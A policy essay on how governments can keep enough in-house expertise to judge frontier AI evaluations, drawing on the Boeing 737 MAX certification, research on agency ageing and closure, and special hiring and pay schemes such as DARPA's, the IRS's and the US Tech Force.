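Suppose a minister has to decide whether to act on METR's November finding. The developer and METR both think the risk is low, but METR thinks an early warning may already have been missed, and most of the best evidence is secret. Without expert staff, the minister can't judge the evidence and can only decide whom to trust.

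Cotra suggests publishing as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell competent evaluators from friendly ones. A government with few experts could then draw on the whole field's criticism. Publication can't help with evidence that a developer won't release, so somebody in government would need both the right to see that material and the skill to interpret it.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on work it does not fully understand. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

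The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let private engineers carry out some checks on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these engineers itself. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. This work included approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software.

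Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, and it could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The new version could also activate on a single sensor's reading. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the key certification engineers and the officials who decided what pilots needed to learn told the inspector general that they had not. Those officials had let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they believed it would hardly ever operate.

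Several official inquiries followed:

- The National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure. Its simulator tests had left out the confusing alarms that a broken sensor would set off.
- A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had given information in fragments to separate groups of officials. The panel also saw signs that Boeing put undue pressure on employees who were acting for the regulator.
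- An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable in January 2020. It considered delegation effective and recommended improving it.
- The House transportation committee's Democratic majority blamed both Boeing and "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight in September 2020. It found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

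That December Congress passed a law that required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at large aircraft manufacturers.

The comparison with AI is limited because the FAA delegated checks to the manufacturer's own staff, whereas METR is a separate organisation. The case therefore counts more heavily against self-testing than against independent evaluators. The FAA had many capable engineers, but the relevant ones lacked the information they needed, and the House committee found that managers had sometimes overruled the agency's experts after Boeing objected. A core of government experts is therefore necessary, but it must also see the full evidence and have leaders who will listen to it.

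### How large the core must be

The political scientist Donald Kettl called this the problem of the "smart buyer" in *Sharing Power* (1993). A government that contracts out its work still has to know what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has received. There seems to be no accepted estimate of how many experts that takes. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers, or one overseer for every 33 employees. That was evidently too few, but the ratio doesn't show how many would have been enough.

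Staff turnover gives a rough minimum for an AI body. Suppose the core covers five fields, such as cyber-attacks and biological misuse, and each specialist has a 30 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, as in the earlier staff-mix example. If each field has *n* specialists and nobody replaces those who leave within the year, the chance that at least one field ends the year with no specialist is:

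1 − (1 − 0.3ⁿ)⁵

| Specialists per field | Total specialists | Chance that at least one field has none left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 10 | 38% |
| 3 | 15 | 13% |
| 4 | 20 | 4% |

A core of five or ten specialists would be fragile, while 15 to 20 would usually keep every field covered. At the $250,000 each assumed earlier, 20 people would cost half of the American centre's regular budget. The staffing estimate assumes that people leave independently of one another, so it understates the danger of a political shock that drives several out at once. It also includes only the staff needed to preserve expertise, and a government that commissioned a lot of testing would need more people to check it.

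Those specialists would still be difficult to recruit, and checking other people's tests may be a less attractive job than running them. They could also lose skill, because someone who has not tested a model for two years may no longer notice when a contractor has given the model poor tools. The core would therefore have to run some tests itself, with its own computing budget and access to unreleased models.

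## Do public agencies get worse as they get older?

A small core of government testers would age like any other unit, so even a government that outsources most of its testing has to consider how age affects an agency's performance. Few researchers have measured this directly. Many more have studied how long agencies survive, which is easier to measure but a much weaker indicator of how good they are.

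### Direct tests of rigidity

Meier and Plumlee conducted the best-known direct test of Bernstein's theory, following eight American regulatory agencies over their whole lives. They found that the agencies did not necessarily lose political support, move closer to the industries they regulated or become more rigid with age. They urged policymakers to rethink the usual explanations for regulatory failure.

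This is good evidence that agencies don't always decline as they age. It is weaker evidence against a tendency to decline, because a moderate tendency would be hard to distinguish from chance with only eight agencies.

Bassein and Schulman proposed modelling the growth of agencies and programmes as an oscillation, in which a slow period can lead into a fast one. They suggested that agencies might not follow a single path from youth to old age. If they were right, a researcher who watched an agency for only ten years could mistake a slow period for permanent decline.

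The closest evidence on technical edge comes from private companies. *Aging, Obsolescence, and Organizational Innovation* (Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart, 2000) compared the patents of semiconductor and biotechnology firms of different ages. Older firms tended to patent more, but their inventions fitted less well with the latest technology. This resembles what Downs expected of ageing bureaus. Companies differ from government units in many ways, but the finding is a reason not to judge a technical body by how much it produces.

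### Counting closures

It is much easier to find out when an agency closed than whether it had become rigid. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 175 American agencies that existed in 1923, or 15 per cent, were gone by 1973. Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that this sample makes agencies look more durable than they are, because it leaves out every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

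Lewis instead used the government's official manual to trace 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 per cent) had closed, though the article gives the figure as 62 per cent.

An agency counted as closed if the government abolished it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Closure in this sense does not always destroy expertise. When Congress ended the National Biological Service in the mid-1990s, for example, most of its staff moved to the US Geological Survey.

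To see how age affects closure, researchers calculate a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has survived until then. If a government founds 100 agencies on the same day, the hazard rate in their tenth year is the share of agencies still open at the start of that year that close during it.

| Year | Agencies at the start | Closures during the year | Hazard rate |
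|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 96 | 12 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 84 | 12 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% |

Twelve agencies close in each of the second and third years, but the hazard rate is higher in the third because fewer agencies are left. After five years, 58 remain. With the hazard rate, researchers can also use agencies that were still open when the data ended, since each one contributes information for every year it survived.

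### The riskiest ages

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of closure started low, peaked at about five years and then fell. They studied 398 agencies from Lewis's data, leaving out those meant to be temporary. By the end of 1997, 227 of the 398 had closed, and the median survival time was 12 years. They concluded that neither of two earlier views was right. Downs thought that older bureaus were less likely to die because they had had more time to gain allies, while theories of agency design imply that they are more likely to die, since the coalition that protects a new agency breaks up over time.

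They attribute this to the time politicians need to learn about an agency. A new agency might turn out to be incompetent or disobedient, but the evidence comes from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so politicians wait until they are fairly sure it should close. After many years without a disaster, an agency looks safe to keep.

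Carpenter and Lewis also estimated the risk separately for each year of age, allowing for differences in party control, the federal budget and other conditions. Converted into odds relative to the first year, their estimates for the first ten years are:

| Year of life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of closure (first year = 1) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

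The fall in risk after year five is better established than the rise before it. A gap as large as the one between the first and fifth years would arise by chance about one time in ten, and the risk in the second year looks as high as in the fifth. The estimates for years 12 and 19 are also high, though they are based on fewer agencies.

A second dataset shows a similar pattern. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) followed 142 federal agencies outside the cabinet departments from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 closed. In the paper's simplest model, agencies aged three to nine faced about 3.3 times the yearly risk of closure of those under three, and about 3.6 times that of those aged nine to eighteen. The two datasets cover some of the same agencies, so they are not fully independent.

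Their main question was whether agencies crowd one another out. The number of independent agencies varied between 47 and 75. Once it passed 66, each extra agency made all of them less likely to survive, probably because they were competing for limited money and political attention. Agencies founded in crowded years were also less likely to survive later on.

AI testing may be getting crowded too. The American centre now shares the field with the National Security Agency and the other bodies that Trump's June 2026 order directed to develop cyber tests. But the crowding result is about the whole population of independent agencies and may not apply to a few units doing similar work.

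### Why agencies close

Politics has a large effect on whether agencies survive. In Lewis's 2002 data, an agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its founding. If one party had controlled both Congress and the presidency when the agency began, and the other party later controlled both, the risk more than tripled. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found something similar in *After Enactment* (2010), which tracked 2,059 federal domestic programmes founded between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more vulnerable when the party make-up of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created it.

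Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when the government's deficit was large, even though politicians often justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency has upfront costs, such as severance pay and moving its work elsewhere, which may deter a government that is short of cash.

The agencies of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal are a partial exception to the political pattern. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 organisations created during his first term, from 1933 to 1936. Nineteen lasted five years or less and 20 lasted at least fifty, including 16 that were still open at the end of 2007. Of the organisations that closed, 83 per cent closed while Roosevelt's party, the Democrats, held both the presidency and Congress. Some were relief agencies, which had less to do once the worst of the Depression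 was over. A friendly government might likewise close an AI testing unit because it thought the job was done.

### Whether protection and adaptation help

Governments can give an agency some legal protection from politicians. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, looked at whether agencies with several kinds of protection survived longer, using 416 agencies from the same post-war data. Agencies that bypassed the White House's normal budget review had an almost 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for others. Agencies whose leaders had fixed terms by law had a chance of about 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for others. Agencies created by Congress also lasted longer than those created by executive action.

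These fifty-year figures are mostly projections, because the data cover only 52 years and few of the agencies could have reached fifty. Only 39 agencies bypassed the budget review, and some of those belonged to Congress or the courts. Other things being equal, agencies run by a board or commission were less likely to survive than those run by a single head.

According to the New Deal study, independence can hurt a young agency and help an older one. Organisations outside the existing bureaucracy faced a higher risk at first, but a lower one after about five and a half years. In Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen's fuller model, independence roughly doubled the risk at age three and halved it at age ten. A new independent agency has no parent department to defend it and may not yet have allies of its own. This is a reason to be careful about when to make an AI institute independent, though the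 evidence is limited to 63 organisations founded in an economic emergency.

Agencies can also try to protect themselves by adapting. In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) tested whether this helps agencies survive, using the same 142 agencies as the crowding study. They recorded every change to an agency's mission in the government manual. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times. Overall, changing the mission had no significant effect on survival.

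The timing of a mission change seemed to matter. An agency that changed its mission one year before Congress passed a law affecting it had more than seven times the usual risk of closure. For an agency that changed its mission two years after the law, the risk was about 88 per cent lower than usual. Boin, Kofman and colleagues conclude that agencies are safest when they follow politicians instead of trying to anticipate them.

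I would not read this as proof that early adaptation is fatal.

An agency that fears abolition has good reason to rewrite its mission, so the threat of abolition may have come before the rewrite. Similarly, when Congress gives an agency new duties, it has already decided to keep that agency. Even if following politicians is the safest way for an agency to survive, it could be a bad way to keep its technical edge, because a testing body has to start work on a new danger before legislators notice it.

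### Why survival is a poor measure of quality

Lewis argued in 2004 that protected agencies last because their policies stay close to what Congress wants. If so, an agency's survival shows that its policies suit Congress, which may not care how expert the agency is.

Some expert bodies closed partly because they annoyed politicians, so their closure doesn't show that their experts had lost their edge. In the 1950s, Dwight Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics. Lewis reports that its forecasts of cotton prices had angered some members of Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, lasted from 1972 until a new Republican majority ended it in 1995. The Republicans said they were saving money, but Carpenter and Lewis write that many of them resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health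 care.

Survival also distorts any comparison between old and young agencies, because the old ones are those that nobody has closed. This selection effect can be large enough to hide a real decline.

Suppose there are 100 testing units. Half are good and score 80 on some measure of quality, and half are poor and score 40, so the average is 60. Each year 5 per cent of the good units and 20 per cent of the poor ones close. After ten years, about 30 good units and 5 poor ones remain. Their average score is 74, and the overall hazard rate (the share of units that close each year) has fallen from 12.5 per cent to about 7 per cent, although no unit has improved or become less likely to close.

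If every unit also loses one point of quality a year, the survivors still average 64 after ten years. A researcher who compared them with a new group averaging 60 would conclude that agencies improve with age, even though every unit had got worse.

The bias is reversed if governments tend to close the units that bring them bad news. The surviving agencies would then be worse than average, and age would look more harmful than it is. Following the same agencies over time, as Meier and Plumlee did, avoids much of this problem, but only agencies that survived have histories long enough to study.

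### Has rulemaking slowed down?

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about how American agencies write regulations. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), Thomas McGarity argued that a process meant to be quick and flexible had become slow and rigid, or ossified. In the basic process, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and issues a final version with a short explanation. Over time, courts began to demand detailed answers to objections, presidents required economic analysis and White House review, and Congress required additional studies.

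McGarity thought that agencies wrote fewer major rules and relied more on informal guidance because a major rule could take years of staff time and still lose in court. They also left outdated rules in place, because revising one meant going through the whole process again.

*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, 1990) describes a federal programme that Congress set up in 1966 to make carmakers adopt safer technology. After defeats in court during the 1970s, the responsible agency shifted its effort from setting new standards to recalling defective cars. It was then only about ten years old, so even a young agency can retreat from its most technical work.

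Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the theory on large numbers of rules. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements did not seem to stop agencies from issuing rules or, in most cases, from issuing them in reasonable time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, when many of the new requirements were introduced, and found mixed and fairly weak evidence of serious or widespread ossification.

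Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are minor and uncontroversial, and that nobody had expected those to slow down. The theory concerns the few important rules that companies are likely to challenge. A count of finished rules also leaves out any that an agency was afraid to start.

The record of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on workplace hazards, supports Pierce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. These standards are among the most technical rules any agency writes, so they are a closer comparison for AI testing than most rules in a general count. Both sides can be right if agencies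 produce routine rules quickly and difficult ones very slowly.

Even so, ossification depends on more than an agency's age. Courts, presidents and Congress impose many of the requirements on new and old agencies alike, so a new agency starts with procedures that have built up over decades. If procedure is the main problem, an AI body could be slow from the start, and the remedy would be to change or waive the procedures instead of replacing the agency.

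The EU AI Office, as a regulator, could face this problem directly. The other AI bodies face a milder version when lawyers, security officials and developers review a report before publication. Pierce's objection also applies, because a count of published reports leaves out any difficult assessment that a body never finishes.

### What this means for bodies that are three years old

The British and American bodies turned three in November 2026, so they are entering the ages at which American agencies have most often closed. This is a reason to expect attempts to abolish, merge or reorganise them over the next few years, but not to expect their testing to get worse.

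Even the forecast about closure is tentative, because neither body would have qualified for the main datasets. Lewis left out research bodies and offices too small to appear in the government manual, while the studies of 142 agencies left out units inside cabinet departments. All the survival studies described here are also American. Congress and the president often have to agree to close a federal agency, whereas a British prime minister can rearrange departments much more easily, as Burnham did in July 2026. British units may be more exposed to a change of prime minister and less affected by age.

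The definition of closure also causes problems for small units. The UK institute changed its name in 2025 and its parent department in 2026. Under Lewis's rules, it would count as closed if a researcher decided that its functions had also changed, even if the same people still ran the same tests.

Slow decline would be almost impossible to see so far. If a body lost half its technical edge over twenty years at a steady rate, it would have lost only about 10 per cent after three. Outsiders could not detect a loss that small from a few dozen reports, especially when the models tested change between reports. A rapid decline would be easier to notice, but studies that track agencies over decades provide little evidence of how often one happens within three years.

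The research is therefore a weak starting point for judging AI evaluation bodies. Meier and Plumlee's results make it unreasonable to assume that an agency is declining just because it is getting older, and none of these studies measured whether government scientists were keeping up with a fast-moving industry. Anyone who claims that an AI body has lost or kept its edge needs evidence about that body's own staff, speed and findings.

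## Do special pay and hiring powers work?

Governments have often tried to maintain the skills of expert units by changing whom they can hire, what they can pay and how long people stay. American agencies provide the best evidence, because Congress often limits the number of special posts and auditors later count how many the agencies filled. Agencies have to use these powers for them to help, but filling every post doesn't prove that a unit has kept its technical edge.

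### Experts on short terms

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has relied on temporary experts for most of its history. It has about 100 programme managers, who usually stay three to five years. Their identity badges show the date they are due to leave.

In 1998 Congress let DARPA appoint up to 20 scientists and engineers from outside government without the normal civil service procedures. It later raised the limit to 140. These appointments last up to four years and can be extended by two, and DARPA can pay more than ordinary federal scales allow. DARPA also borrows people from universities, so not all of the 100 managers were appointed under this power.

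DARPA can offer recruits discretion as well as money. A programme manager designs a programme, chooses the outside research teams, and can stop paying a team that makes no progress. Gailmard and Patty's argument that discretion keeps experts in government fits this job well. Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs and two colleagues argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019) that this discretion is central to DARPA's model. They think the model suits fields where the goal is clear but the technology is immature, but warn that there is little systematic evidence of how well it works.

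DARPA's imitators have had mixed results. Congress authorised ARPA-E, a version for energy research, in 2007. Its director can appoint between 70 and 120 specialists outside civil service rules, and programme directors serve renewable three-year terms. A National Academies committee concluded in *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) that the agency was working as intended and credited much of this to the authority of its programme directors. Anna Goldstein and three colleagues found in 2020 that start-ups with early ARPA-E grants patented more than comparable firms, but were no more likely to succeed as businesses.

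The Homeland Security version, HSARPA, dates from 2002 and did much worse. It copied the short staff terms, but these were evidently not enough on their own. HSARPA sat inside the new department's science directorate and never had DARPA's control over money and projects.

DARPA's approach would be harder for an AI evaluation body to copy than it was for an energy agency. When a DARPA manager leaves, the programme can end too, and outside teams hold most of the technical knowledge. An evaluation body has to compare this year's AI models with last year's, so it needs someone who remembers how the earlier tests worked and where they went wrong.

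The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American university research, uses a gentler form of rotation. Under a 1970 law, it borrows academics for up to two years, extendable by two more. They remain employees of their universities, which keep their jobs open, and NSF reimburses most of their pay. This lets NSF exceed federal pay limits without a special power. Its inspector general calculated that 184 full-time visitors in 2012 cost about $6.7 million a year more than permanent staff would have, or about $36,000 each.

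NSF may not get all the benefit of its visiting scientists. *Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, 2019) found that when visitors returned to their universities, their colleagues there won more research funding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2018 that NSF had no agency-wide strategy for balancing visitors with permanent staff and had not evaluated what the visitors contributed. In 2025 NSF planned to cut the number of visitors sharply. Visitors are easy to send home, so their positions are vulnerable when a government wants to shrink an agency.

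### The tax agency's critical pay

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the clearest record of what happens when a special power works and then expires. In 1998 Congress let it employ up to 40 experts at a time, on terms of up to four years, and pay them up to the vice-president's salary. The scheme, called streamlined critical pay, was mainly for people who could modernise the agency's computer systems.

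The agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2014), found that the IRS had used the power properly. It counted 168 posts filled between 1998 and 2013, more than half of them in information technology. Although the scheme was temporary, about 39 appointees moved to other IRS appointments when their first term or project ended. TIGTA puts this at 38 per cent, which implies a group of about 103 people, not all 168.

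Paying above the normal ceiling for senior executives cost little, about $1.7 million from 2010 to 2013, according to TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Has Not Used Critical Position Pay Authority* (2017). Hiring under the scheme was also fast, partly because from 2009 the Treasury let the IRS commissioner approve appointments. TIGTA noted in its 2014 review that this removed an important check. Auditors will often object to fast hiring routes for this reason, and the objection will often be valid.

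Congress let the power expire in September 2013, and the IRS asked for it back every year. By March 2017 only six of the experts remained, all due to leave by that September. The IRS could have applied to use a similar power open to the whole government, but it did not, because its officials expected Congress to restore the old one.

Hardly any other agency used the government-wide power either. The law allowed up to 800 people to receive critical pay at any one time, but in 2015 only four did. The FBI had permission for 24 posts and filled none. NIST, the parent agency of the US AI centre, had one such post, which paid $183,300 instead of $158,700.

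TIGTA traced the low take-up partly to the approval process. An agency had to show that it had tried and failed to fill the post in other ways, then persuade both the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, and the White House budget office. OPM estimated that the process took several weeks to several months. Some agencies had better pay powers of their own, and some disliked paying a specialist more than the specialist's manager.

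Congress restored the IRS scheme in July 2019, almost six years after it lapsed. TIGTA's *Streamlined Critical Pay Authority for Information Technology Positions Is Being Successfully Implemented* (2021) reported that by February 2021 the agency had filled seven of the ten posts it had identified. Four of the seven recruits were generally earning less than they had in the private sector. One post attracted 210 applicants, of whom 44 met the basic requirements and one received an offer. After a candidate accepted, background and tax checks took four to six weeks. Federal News Network reported that the IRS needed six to eight weeks to bring someone on board.

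The revived power was also set to end, on 30 September 2025. The U.S. Code's *Streamlined critical pay authority for information technology positions* still showed that date in a version updated in March 2026, so Congress appears to have let a successful scheme lapse twice.

Ordinary fast-track hiring helped the IRS less. The agency had several direct-hire powers, like the one the US AI centre has used, yet TIGTA (2024) found that 18,985 of its 52,789 hires in the 2022 and 2023 financial years, or 36 per cent, took longer than an OPM standard. The total includes hires made without these powers, so it doesn't show how long direct hiring alone took. Faster hiring could also mean less careful selection. In an earlier audit, TIGTA found that the technology division had used direct hire and mass recruitment to fill 2,427 posts without interviewing applicants. The division had used its retention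 incentive only twice in six years.

### A new personnel system for cyber experts

In 2014 Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to try something more ambitious, a separate personnel system for cybersecurity staff with its own jobs, pay and tests of ability. The department expected to launch this Cyber Talent Management System in early 2020, according to Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019). It launched in November 2021, seven years after the law.

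Recruitment then started very slowly. The program had made four hires by August 2022, against a first-year goal of 150 (Defense One, *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program*, 2022), and 80 by April 2023 (Nextgov, *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires*, 2023). By a later count, the program had made 345 job offers and had 189 employees (ExecutiveGov, *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*). The department's inspector general eventually put the total at several hundred, against an original estimate of 2,000 (FEDagent, *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*).

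Eric Hysen, then the department's chief information officer, acknowledged that it had taken too long to turn the legal power into a working scheme. The first hire took six months. The inspector general also blamed complicated security clearances, inconsistent practices across the department and pay that was still below private salaries. The DHS experience is a reason not to design a whole new personnel system when the immediate need is to hire a few dozen people. The UK institute's class approvals changed much less and produced appointments sooner.

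The 2014 law also gave recruits three years of probation instead of the usual one, so the dismissals of probationary staff in early 2025 put at risk the jobs of people the department had spent years trying to attract. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian networks, went from about 3,300 employees in January 2025 to 2,389 in the latest figure MeriTalk reported. By September 2026 it was rebuilding and had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

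CISA also ran a retention scheme, which received more than $138 million between the 2020 and 2024 financial years. The bonuses were meant to keep people with scarce cyber skills, but CISA paid some of the money to staff without those skills. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025) also reported $1.4 million in back payments that the rules did not permit. A bonus that goes to almost everyone is easier to administer and causes fewer arguments, but it does little to close the gap between a specialist's pay and an outside offer.

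### Higher pay for a whole agency

American financial regulators avoid part of this problem because their higher pay covers the whole workforce. Congress freed the banking regulators from the standard federal pay scale in 1989 and did the same for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2002. GAO had reported in 2001 that about a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000.

Departures fell after the SEC raised pay, but the collapse of the technology boom had also made private jobs scarcer, so higher pay was not the only cause. Higher pay also doesn't always fill posts. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is one of the better-paying agencies. When it reviewed its supervision of Signature Bank, which failed in 2023, it found that an average of about 40 per cent of its large-bank examination posts in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff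 since 2020. Private banks compete hardest for examiners in New York, much as private employers compete hardest for AI testers in London and San Francisco.

These pay scales have lasted for decades, probably because they have no end date and nobody has to justify them for each appointment. But they don't protect an agency from a government that wants fewer staff. In 2025 the SEC offered employees $50,000 to leave, and its workforce fell by about 15 per cent.

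The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines and medical devices, used higher pay selectively at first and then more broadly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 let it appoint scientific, technical and professional staff outside normal hiring rules and pay them more. The FDA first used this power in February 2018. By June 2019 it had added only 40 to 50 people, according to Pink Sheet's *Cures Act Hiring Authority Expansion Could Help Recruitment Woes* (2019). Citeline's *US FDA Expands 'Cures' Hiring Authority To Fill Variety Of Open Positions* later reported about 80.

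The FDA at first reserved the power mainly for leaders, then opened it to a wider range of jobs. GAO found that it helped the agency's three medical product centres hire faster and offer higher salaries. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the drug centre came to use it as widely as possible. The smaller biologics centre used it to hire and keep cancer and blood specialists, but worried about the cost of extending it to everyone, as a small AI body would.

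Another part of the same act expanded a special service for senior scientists from 500 to 2,000 places and raised top pay to $400,000, but it had no effect for years. *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* (Mezher, 2020) reported that the health department had not used the new powers by May 2020.

### Tech Force and part-time reserves

The largest recent experiment is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 engineers, mostly early in their careers, for two-year jobs across the government. MeriTalk reported expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Earlier programs were smaller. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for young technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 group, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

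OPM assesses applicants once and gives agencies a shared list from which they can hire. The first lists went out in March 2026, as Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) reported. This removes a lot of duplicated work, but FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) shows how much delay remained:

| Date in 2026 | People who had started work |
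|---|---|
| May | 10, of about 200 hired |
| June | About 60 |
| November | About 500, against a goal of 1,000 |

Five hundred people in under a year is a good result by federal standards, and much better than that of the DHS scheme. But the May figures show that agencies could choose people quickly and still take a long time to get them started. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained about slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's approval programme for cloud services, wrote in August that the legal preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post.

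Nobody yet knows whether Tech Force will keep people, because its first two-year terms end in 2028. OPM designed it partly as a route into private companies. A November 2026 House bill would give the fellows a faster path to permanent federal jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Agencies have also begun to create their own versions, such as War Force, which the Pentagon launched in June (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). A version for AI testing would be an obvious next step, although early-career engineers are unlikely to replace people who have built frontier models.

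Another approach is to let experts work for the government part-time while keeping their private jobs. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta and Palantir, as part-time officers expected to serve about 120 hours a year. Since 2021, members of Congress have proposed a civilian digital reserve whose members would work for the government about 30 days a year. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed a talent exchange so that agencies could quickly lend AI specialists to one another.

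A reserve could help an AI body in an emergency, such as the sudden release of a dangerous open-weight model. A reserve is less suitable for routine testing before release, because many of the best reservists would work for developers, and no company would want a competitor's employee examining its unreleased model. There is also little public evidence yet of what the army's part-time officers have achieved.

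### What short terms bring in and take out

Fixed terms bring in people who know current technology and remove people who know the organisation. The balance depends heavily on how long the terms are. Suppose a testing unit keeps the same number of staff, start dates are evenly spread, and everyone leaves after a full term.

| Length of term | Average time in the job | Staff who were there two years ago | Staff in their final year |
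|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | None | 50% |
| 3 years | 1.5 years | 33% | 33% |
| 4 years | 2 years | 50% | 25% |
| 6 years | 3 years | 67% | 17% |

With two-year terms, nobody in the unit would remember the tests of two years ago, and half the staff would be looking for their next job. Four-year terms are considerably better, and the average employee would still have left industry or academia only two years earlier. DARPA and the IRS both chose terms of about four years, while Tech Force and the UK institute's hiring exceptions use two.

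A unit can reduce the knowledge it loses when temporary experts leave by mixing them with permanent staff, as NSF does. DARPA depends on long-serving support staff and contractors who know how its programmes run. A testing body's permanent staff should include some of the people who design and interpret tests. If only administrators are permanent, the unit will keep its procedures but lose the knowledge of why a particular test gave a misleading result.

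### Testing a future employer

A tester who expects to work for a developer soon may not want to embarrass it, or may want to impress it by finding a serious flaw. Research on other regulators supports both possibilities.

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan and three colleagues, tracked 336 SEC lawyers. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher in court, as we would expect if they were advertising their skill, though there was some evidence that those based in Washington had been softer. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more people moved between banks and their regulators, in both directions, when enforcement was strict. Banks seemed to want people who understood the rules, and strict enforcement made that knowledge more valuable.

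By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be of lower quality.

AI testing resembles both the lawyer's job and the patent examiner's. Court cases are public, so a tough lawyer gains a reputation with many possible employers, while few people besides the applicant notice a lenient patent decision. Evaluation bodies often keep their findings about unreleased models secret, so testers are closer to patent examiners in this respect. But developers hire safety researchers because they are good at finding problems, which gives testers a reason to be tough. Publishing more findings under the testers' names would strengthen that incentive.

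Cooling-off rules are the usual remedy. For a year after leaving, senior US officials generally may not lobby their old agency on someone else's behalf, and senior bank examiners may not work for a bank they recently examined. Marc Law and Cheryl Long (2011) found that state utility commissioners in states with such laws were less likely to move to private companies, but also had less expertise.

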